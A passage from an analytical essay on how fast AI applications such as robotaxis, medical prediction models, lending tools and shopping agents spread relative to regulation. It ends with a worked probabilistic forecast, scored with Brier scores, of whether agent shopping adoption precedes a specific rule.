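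General law has worked worst for companion chatbots. Italy applied data protection law to Replika within six years of its launch, and American product liability law was applied to Character.AI only after a child had died. Adults have had even less protection, although the law came before half of them were using AI this way. A forecaster who checked only whether the law came before majority adoption would have counted companion chatbots for adults as a success for oversight.

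## AI uses slowed by approval, liability or cost of failure

A doctor could try an AI scribe within weeks of hearing about it, and a student could try ChatGPT the same evening. Some other AI uses have spread far more slowly, even after the technology seemed to work. If a forecaster could recognise the slower uses in advance, regulators could attend to the faster ones first.

### The case for slow diffusion

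Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay behind Narayanan's talk, that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them happen at different speeds, so a sudden jump in model capabilities need not produce a sudden jump in use.

Some progress depends on real-world use. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed road trials, which developers could expand only as fast as safety allowed. That process took two decades. Organisations are also slow to change. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines.

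Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict individuals' behavior and make decisions about them, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most of these applications used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it may encounter. They add that regulators such as the FDA often enforce limits on adoption.

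Narayanan and Kapoor still say that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. However, their list covers only decisions that institutions make about people, so it would not include a patient asking a chatbot about chest pain.

### Clarifications and replies

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI could offer its "thinking" models to a huge number of people at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

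*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, is the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group, which also wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can use a new prediction tool, but a doctor can paste a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco area, reports that many colleagues do this. The group also cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

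The 76 and 12 percent figures probably differ mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions, and "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions on a diagnosis. Neither figure measures how often doctors followed the advice. The reply is still convincing about approval steps, which slowed companies' use of cloud services much more than their employees' use. It is less convincing about danger, because a doctor who consults a chatbot can still reject bad advice before it affects the patient.

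*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that companies willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, will outcompete cautious ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and reveals little about AI. That is a fair objection to calling AI "normal", but regulators still need to know how slowly institutions adopt AI to estimate how much time is left.

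The two camps disagree less about the next few years. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both expect fairly gradual diffusion until AI can do virtually everything top humans can. They also think AI may still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, since an attacker has no organisation to persuade.

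The evidence since the essay came out is mixed. AI assisted 6.3 percent of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, which is still shallow use but up from the essay's estimate of 0.5 to 3.5 percent for August 2024. Low use among clerks and prescribers fits the essay's argument, but most hospitals with Epic's records system adopted AI scribes in under two years, which fits it badly. Narayanan and Kapoor regard transcription as mundane, but a note that leaves out an allergy could seriously hurt a patient.

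### Driverless taxis

Google started its self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In California a developer needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and then to open the service to the public. It also needs permits from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023.

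One crash can end a company's business. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because regulators there thought Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

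Permits explain only part of the delay. Arizona required little more than notice from the company, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eleven years after the project began. Almost three more years passed before it could charge for them in San Francisco. California's extra permits therefore probably account for at most three of the fourteen years, and perhaps less, since Phoenix's wide streets and lack of rain make it easier to drive in.

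Proving that self-driving cars are safe takes a lot of driving. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Even with no deaths, a company would need about 250 million miles to be 95 percent confident that its cars' death rate was lower. By October 2023, Waymo's cars had driven roughly seven million miles without a driver. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the current pace at 50 million miles a quarter, so driving 250 million miles would now take five quarters. Less serious crashes are more common, so companies can compare those rates sooner, and Waymo's researchers have reported far fewer injuries than human drivers cause on comparable roads.

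Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers and criticise the resistance to them. If they are right, some of the delay in adopting the cars has led to avoidable deaths.

Waymo's robotaxi fleet is now growing fast. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company has 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025, so its fleet has been doubling roughly once a year, and the plan requires it to double about every six months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling in ten weeks. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counts 15 American metropolitan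 areas with a service. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Safety problems have not stopped Waymo's expansion. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, and the company recalled its software that December. Also in December, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights.

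Even so, few people depend on the service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. At that rate, the average Californian takes about one ride every two years. Specific rules were in place well before most people used the service, so a forecast that oversight would come first would have been right.

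### Diagnostic devices

By July 2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them for radiology. The list covers products that companies are allowed to sell, including many that few hospitals have bought.

Insurance claims give a rough idea of how much medical AI is used. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for the billing codes that cover AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting eye damage from diabetes, had more than 10,000 claims. Claims undercount AI in radiology because insurers rarely pay separately for software that helps a radiologist read a scan. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30 percent of radiologists said they used AI.

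An AI application can be approved long before it is widely used. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the image. Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 insurance claims for this kind of test in the following five years, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes and most of them should have regular eye exams. Cost is a more likely explanation for the slow uptake than FDA approval, because clinics had to buy a special camera and the test had no dedicated billing code until 2021.

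Prediction software inside hospital record systems has spread much further. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 79 percent had models from their electronic records supplier.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic's model estimated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes so that staff could treat it early. Narayanan and Kapoor use the model to explain why caution is sensible, because it looked accurate in Epic's own tests and then performed badly in hospitals. But hundreds of hospitals were already using it when Andrew Wong and colleagues published their independent test in 2021, which fits poorly with the claim that safety-critical uses spread slowly.

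Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and 88 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would score the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 percent in Epic's figures. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged had received antibiotics promptly.

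Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly repeated what the doctor had noticed. A later Michigan study supports this. The model's scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection identified the right patient 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

"AI as Normal Technology" attributes the sepsis model's error to the difficulty of checking complex models. But the original model was a form of logistic regression, one of the old, simple techniques that the paper says cautious institutions prefer, so choosing a simple model would not necessarily have prevented the error.

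The model spread easily because it came with Epic's records system. A hospital that already had the system did not need a new supplier, contract or data connection, so its IT staff could switch the model on. In effect, the hospital had approved the model when it bought the records system years earlier. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic also gave financial rewards to hospitals that used more of its features, including this one.

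The FDA had not reviewed Epic's sepsis model. A 2016 law removed some decision software from the agency's authority but left the status of sepsis alerts unclear. The FDA did not say in final guidance that such alerts were medical devices until September 2022. That year Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

Suppliers still deliver AI the way they delivered sepsis predictors, which AI Futures Project dismisses, perhaps rightly, as a relic of the 2010s. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports that Epic has put AI into thousands of hospitals, most of which never made a deliberate decision to buy it. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 84 percent of American health systems had an AI committee but only 10 percent kept an automated inventory of the AI they were running. *The deployment has already happened* says the hospital chain Providence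 launched twelve Epic AI tools in April 2026 alone.

Hospitals could catch a bad model by testing it on their own patients. In Nong and colleagues' data, 61 percent of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy this way. The US health research agency, AHRQ, now urges hospitals to compare a tool's real performance with the supplier's figures, but its advice isn't binding.

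### Lending and insurance

Lenders faced demanding rules long before they had modern AI. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, and lenders generally have to give rejected applicants the main reasons. In 2011, federal bank regulators issued guidance asking banks to have their models checked by people who had not built them. A lender can easily explain a regression with ten variables, but a model with thousands is harder to explain.

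Nassr and Mueller (2026), in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, write that financial rules generally apply whatever technology a firm uses. But firms applying these rules to AI struggle to decide how fair a model has to be and what a "human in the loop" should do, which may hold back adoption. Nassr and Mueller also warn that supervisors have limited data on how much AI financial firms use.

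The available surveys show that AI is common in finance but is seldom used to make decisions without human involvement. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2024 that 75 percent of the British financial firms they surveyed used AI, up from 58 percent two years earlier. Only 2 percent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. American insurance regulators found in 2022 that 88 percent of car insurers used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes both insurers with a working claims model and insurers with only a vague plan.

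This mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it also matters who bears the loss from a mistake. A lender loses money when it approves a bad loan. When it refuses a good borrower, it loses only the profit, but the borrower may lose a house. Lenders therefore have a stronger reason to prevent bad loans than mistaken refusals.

A lawsuit filed in November 2023 accuses the health insurer UnitedHealth of using a model called nH Predict to cut short older patients' nursing care. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions. If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth saved money from the model's mistakes, at least when patients didn't appeal. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

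### Uses banned early

Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but the penalty provisions took effect only in August 2025, and many member states were late to name the authorities responsible.

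There is little public evidence on whether employers comply with the ban. No authority appears to have announced a fine under it by the end of 2025, which could mean that employers obeyed it or that nobody was checking. Employees may not know that software is analysing their voices on calls, and so may never complain.

Suppliers had already begun withdrawing such tools when the ban came in, so low use today would not prove that the ban worked. HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Microsoft said in 2022 that it would retire its tool for inferring emotions from faces, citing doubts about the science. General law also covered a similar use before the ban. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) for using software that assessed emotions in recorded customer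 calls.

Employers can also switch to inferring emotions from written text, which the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban because text is not biometric data. A company barred from analysing emotions in its staff's voices could still run similar software on their emails, subject to privacy and employment law.

San Francisco's 2019 ban on face recognition by city agencies gives slightly better evidence on compliance. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other forces to run face searches for them at least five times since the ban. Five known requests in five years is few for a large police force, so the ban probably changed what officers did. But there may have been more requests, because officers who broke the ban had good reason not to leave a record.

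### Telling the causes apart

Rules, liability, unreliable technology and cost can all make an AI use spread slowly. Each predicts that use will rise after a different change.

| Main cause of slowness | Use should rise when |
|---|---|
| Rules | A government grants a permit or drops a requirement |
| Liability | Somebody else accepts responsibility for mistakes |
| Unreliability | Errors become rarer while the rules stay the same |
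| Cost | The price falls or somebody else starts to pay |

These changes often happen together. California gave Waymo its permits partly because the cars had become more reliable, so growth after a permit doesn't prove that the permit requirement had been the obstacle. It helps to compare places with different rules, such as Phoenix and San Francisco, and to look at what limits a use once it has its permits. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, so the company has to pay for almost two miles of driving to sell one, a problem that more permits would not fix.

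Liability is the hardest cause to isolate, because companies seldom take it on for their customers. Mercedes-Benz accepted it for Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car in slow motorway traffic while the driver looks away. Few customers bought it, and in January 2026 the company left it out of its updated S-Class, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. Accepting liability evidently doesn't increase adoption much if the product does little, but one expensive option on luxury cars can't show how much liability matters elsewhere. A better test would compare doctors' use of the same AI tool before and after a state changed its malpractice law, with doctors in neighbouring states as the control group.

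The EU postponed its requirements for AI in hiring and credit until December 2027, which creates a chance to test whether such rules slow adoption. If European lenders adopt AI no faster during the delay than lenders in countries that never planned such rules, the requirements were probably not holding them back. The test is imperfect because a bank that expects a rule in 2027 may already be preparing for it.

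A forecaster needs to know what is slowing an AI use because some causes can disappear much faster than others. A legislature can abolish a permit in one vote, and a software supplier can make an approval step optional in its next update. But it would still take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to learn whether a new kind of driverless car kills fewer people than human drivers do.

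## Making and scoring a dated forecast

A regulator may know what slows the spread of an AI application without knowing when it will spread. Expert panels and forecasting websites publish probabilities that an event will happen by a given date, and the dates for some of their AI forecasts have now passed.

### What experts expected about adoption

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts from research, industry and policy, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, including answers to three questions about adoption in the United States.

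| Measure | Starting level given to panellists | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% | 18% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% |
| Adults using AI for companionship at least once a day | 6% | 15% |

Each question specifies how it will be resolved. For work hours, the answer will come from a future edition of the St. Louis Fed's study or a similar one that an expert panel selects. The median expert gave a 75 percent chance that the share of work hours would be at least 9 percent in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10 percent. Across all questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a regulator who consulted a single expert would miss much of the range of forecasts.

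The ride-hailing forecast looks bold but possible. LEAP's staff estimated that Americans take 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, so 20 percent would be about 19 million trips a week. If each car gave as many rides as Waymo's did in spring 2025, that would take about 114,000 cars. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Driverless fleets would then have to double roughly once a year, which is about Waymo's recent pace.

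One of the adoption forecasts can already be scored. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a play-money prediction market, lists the panel's median forecasts as 4 percent for 2025 and 8 percent for 2027. The actual share at the end of 2025 was 5.7 percent, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who sits on the panel, counts the 2025 forecast among many that were too low.

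Part of the error came from the starting level. The St. Louis Fed's researchers later revised their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues now put the figure for November 2024 at 4.1 percent, the midpoint of a wide range. Experts who saw a figure of 2 percent expected the share to double, but it rose only about 40 percent from the revised figure. They probably overestimated the growth, even though their forecasts of the level were too low.

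Forecasts of what AI can do were much less accurate. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd notes that it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. One adoption result is weak evidence, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a jump in capability need not produce a similar increase in use.

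Well-known people, by contrast, have often publicly predicted faster change than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, one of which came true. The misses include predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that radiologists would become obsolete. The site picks the "loudest" claims, so its record is a poor guide to how accurate careful forecasters are. Earlier forecasts underestimated how fast hospitals would adopt electronic records and overestimated how fast the internet would spread.

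### Forecasts of AI law

In 2025, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* estimated the chance that a federal law substantively regulating AI would pass before 2026. A qualifying law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or prohibited uses. The crowd's final forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed.

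The Take It Down Act became law that May, but the question's background text treats it as regulating the publication of images rather than AI systems. The Act would have counted under a looser test that accepted any binding rule written for one AI use. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Congress would pass it could still have lost points by misreading the question.

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. In August 2025 its forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that a federal AI bill would pass that year, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). They gave a 35 percent chance of mandatory safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029.

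A broader question for 2026 also allows executive orders. The test in *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a small play-money market that copies the question from Metaculus, is whether the measure imposes "at least one new AI safety requirement on any private entity" that develops or deploys AI models. Traders there put the chance at 37 percent, while 820 forecasters on Metaculus put it at 21 percent. The Metaculus figure probably deserves more weight because the market had attracted very little money.

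The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Of the seven labelled as policy, three were hits, three were partial hits and one was a miss. One of those hits was the prediction that global AI governance would make little progress. None of the predictions has a probability attached, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

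Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which crowds were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that combining subjects can hide large differences between them. Good overall calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI law, on which few questions have resolved.

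Some expert opinion can't be scored. Almost all the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI, but they could keep agreeing no matter what governments did.

### Fixing the question for shopping agents

AI agents that buy goods and make bookings are a good subject for a worked forecast because few people use them yet. More than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026).

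A vague question would be easy to write and hard to settle. *Web agents will go mainstream*, a market based on a *Forbes* columnist's prediction, resolves according to the columnist's own verdict. The worked forecast uses these terms instead:

- **Population:** American adults.
- **Adoption level:** 10 percent say in a national survey that an AI agent completed at least one purchase or booking for them in the past year. The agent must have placed the order, since a recommendation doesn't count.
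- **Rule:** a binding federal or state requirement, already in effect, written for purchases or bookings by AI agents.

Forecasters should decide borderline cases now, before they know which answer would suit them. The State of AI Report's open predictions for 2027 include a Visa or Mastercard rule on liability for agents' purchases, and a state law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. Neither would count here, because the first is a private contract and the second covers only what happens after a purchase. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 already recognises contracts that "electronic agents" help to form, but it doesn't count either because it is general law.

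The definition of adoption matters even more. *Your Next Buyer Could Be An Agent. Stock Two Shelves* (Hex-ko, 2026) contrasts an industry forecast that 8.8 percent of online transactions will go through AI agents in 2029 with another that up to half will involve agents or answer engines. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites an estimate that AI influenced about 20 percent of online holiday sales in 2025, but stresses that agents completed only a small fraction. The report's own prediction that a major retailer would report more than 5 percent of online sales from agents' checkouts did not come true.

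### Reference class, attributes and approval steps

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to provide a starting estimate. One candidate is generative AI itself, which reached about 40 percent of adults in two years. Another is voice shopping through Amazon's Alexa. *The Information* reported in 2018 that only about 2 percent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year. Both let people delegate tasks in ordinary language, but only voice shopping involved spending money without looking at the product.

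Ratings of the five attributes can help a forecaster choose between these classes. The ratings below date from before any surge in use, so hindsight can't have influenced them.

| Attribute | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Medium | An agent saves time on routine orders, but many people enjoy choosing clothes or a hotel |
| Compatibility | Medium | Shoppers already ask AI for advice but hesitate to let it pay |
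| Complexity | Low | A request in ordinary language is enough |
| Trialability | Mixed | A bad choice of socks can go back, but a non-refundable flight can't |
| Observability | Low | A parcel looks the same whoever ordered it |

The evidence on compatibility is fairly direct. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026) shows that nearly half of online shoppers already use AI before buying, but Cawley (2026), in *New study reveals how AI is reshaping how people shop online*, reports that shoppers still don't trust AI enough. Together the ratings suggest that adoption will be slower than for chatbots but faster than for voice shopping.

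Consumers don't need anyone's approval to shop with an AI agent, but the retailer and the bank can both stop the purchase. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on its site through customers' accounts. A bank can decline a payment or ask the customer to confirm it. Retailers will probably admit agents eventually if they lose sales by refusing them. An employer may also have to approve an agent used for business travel.

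Choosing a date still takes a lot of judgement. Suppose the average adult places 40 online orders a year, agents place one in 6,150 of them, and nobody uses an agent twice. About 0.65 percent of adults would then have used one, and reaching 10 percent would take fifteenfold growth, or nearly fourfold a year for two years. If some people used agents repeatedly, fewer adults would have used one, and more growth would be needed. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold surge in agent traffic, but agents that only compare prices also create traffic. A median wait of two years, to December 2028, is therefore possible but somewhat short.

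The closest precedents for the rule are the early state laws on AI scribes, companion chatbots and schoolwork, which arrived roughly two to three years after the products that made these uses popular. OpenAI launched checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, so a similar delay would put a rule in 2027 or 2028. But these precedents include only uses that got a rule, and coding agents still have none. To allow for such cases, a forecaster might choose a median of three years, to December 2029.

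### Combining the two dates

The medians of two and three years and the uncertainty around them are illustrative inputs. Waiting times can't be negative and sometimes turn out very long, so a common choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The spread is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a spread of 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that adoption takes between 1.2 and 3.3 years and about the same chance that the rule takes between 1.8 and 4.9 years.

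Adoption comes first if its wait is shorter. If the two waits are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other, the probability follows in four steps:

- The average difference between the logarithms is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405.
- The spread of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707.
- Zero difference, a tie, therefore lies 0.405 / 0.707 = 0.573 standard deviations below the average.
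- A normal variable lies above that point with probability 0.717, or about 0.72.

The chance that adoption leads by more than a year, which matters more to a regulator, is about 0.49 with the same inputs.

The result is sensitive to the medians. If the median wait for adoption is four years instead of two, the probability that adoption comes first falls to 0.34. Using a lognormal distribution also means assuming that both events eventually happen, but agent shopping could stall as voice shopping did. If there is a 30 percent chance that it never reaches 10 percent of adults, the probability with the two-year median becomes 0.70 × 0.72, or about 0.50.

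### Why independence fails

Rapid adoption can prompt new rules. If millions of people start using shopping agents next year, complaints about wrong orders will reach legislators sooner. The time until an application is widely used and the time until rules arrive would then tend to be positively correlated.

A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms reduces the spread of their difference from 0.707 to 0.5. This raises the probability that adoption comes first to 0.79, even though the rule now responds to adoption. The medians haven't changed, so adoption still usually comes first, and the rule less often arrives early when adoption is slow.

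The correlation shortens the oversight lag when adoption is fast. If adoption takes only 1.2 years and the waits are independent, the median wait for the rule stays at three years, leaving a lag of about 1.8 years. With the correlation, the median falls to 2.3 years and the lag to 1.1. A regulator who saw only the probability rise from 0.72 to 0.79 might conclude that the situation had worsened, even though the lag under fast adoption, the most worrying case, had shrunk by more than a third.

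Early rules could also slow adoption, for example by requiring the customer to confirm every order. The waits would then move in opposite directions, and a correlation of −0.5 gives a probability of 0.68. But a rule that made someone else pay for an agent's mistakes might speed up adoption, so even the sign of the correlation depends on what the rule requires.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.72 would score (1 − 0.72)² = 0.078 if adoption came first, and 0.72² = 0.518 if the rule came first. Anyone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

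A single score is almost worthless as evidence of skill. Even if 0.72 is exactly right, the expected score is 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.25 from guessing 50 percent. Nearly 70 independent forecasts of this kind would be needed for the average to be reliably better than guessing (two standard errors below 0.25). The RAND crowd's 1 percent scored 0.0001, but that was a final forecast on an easy question. In *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), final prices averaged 0.062 in ordinary prediction markets and 0.141 in markets about their creators' own goals. Final prices also have an advantage because traders often have most of the relevant news by then.

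AI makes large batches of forecasts cheaper. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A regulator could therefore get forecasts for a hundred AI uses and start building a track record.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes good forecasts look too low, because the only events that can be counted by then are those that happened early, as Lehmann (2025) points out in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Lehmann examined 2,018 events on Metaculus, 35 of which had deadlines after the data were collected. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. A regulator who in 2028 scored forecasts about a list of AI uses, and counted only the questions that had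 already resolved, would mostly see fast adoption and fast rules.

One remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed. Lehmann prefers to collect probabilities across time from the start. The results below come from illustrative distributions for shopping agents.

| By December | Adoption has reached 10% | A specific rule is in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 1% |
| 2028 | 50% | 21% |
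| 2029 | 79% | 50% |
| 2030 | 92% | 72% |
| 2031 | 97% | 85% |

Each row can be scored when its date arrives, whether or not either event has happened. But the rows aren't independent tests, because a use that passes 10 percent in 2027 also determines the result in the adoption column for every later year.

### What could break the reference class

A software company can switch on an agent inside a product that people already use. More Americans read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots, and hundreds of hospitals got Epic's sepsis model with their records system. If a large retailer gave its app an agent that reordered household goods by default, use could pass 10 percent within months. Suppose something like this has a 20 percent chance of happening and would bring adoption within a year. The rule would then almost never come first, and the overall probability that adoption comes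 first would rise from 0.72 to 0.77.

Offering people a feature that spends their money may not be enough to get them to use it. By Black Friday 2026, ChatGPT had offered checkout to some users for more than a year, yet agents still placed very few orders. Adoption depends largely on whether an agent waits for a request or acts unless the customer objects. An agent that acts by default could also make the survey less reliable, because some customers wouldn't realise that it had placed the order.

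Rapid capability gains could shorten the wait too. LEAP's panel has continued to underestimate them. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. An agent that almost never ordered the wrong thing would remove one reason for distrust, but retailers could still block it, and it might not reassure someone who worries about fraud.

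A published forecast can change the outcome. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that predictions may influence decision-makers or markets and so make the predicted event more likely. A forecast that oversight will come late could have the opposite effect. If legislators respond by cutting the rule's median wait to 1.5 years, the probability that adoption comes first drops to 0.34. The original forecast of 0.72 would then probably get a bad Brier score, even though it had been useful.

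Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities, one if legislators introduce a bill within a year and one if they don't. Only the probability whose condition is met can be scored. It is also unclear how well AI forecasters handle such conditional questions, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the field's remaining challenges.

### How governments use foresight

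The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a framework for the "anticipatory governance" of emerging technologies in 2024. It has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes forecasts like the one above, and agile regulation means rules that governments can test and revise as a technology changes. The framework advises governments, and its publication doesn't show that any of them regulated a technology earlier.

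Evidence that foresight changed a decision is hard to find, because governments seldom record what they would have done without it. British flood policy is one of the better candidates for a case where it did. In 2004 a government foresight project published scenarios for flood risk up to the 2080s, and ministers drew on them in their flood strategy the following year. In July 2007 the government announced that yearly spending on flood protection would rise from about £600 million to £800 million by 2010–11. But severe floods had hit northern England the week before, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the scenarios.

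A government could make the effect of an AI forecast easier to see by committing to a response in advance. For shopping agents, it might announce that officials will start drafting a rule once a survey finds that 3 percent of adults have used one. Anyone could then check whether the survey result led officials to start drafting, and officials would spend less time deciding whether that level of use mattered.
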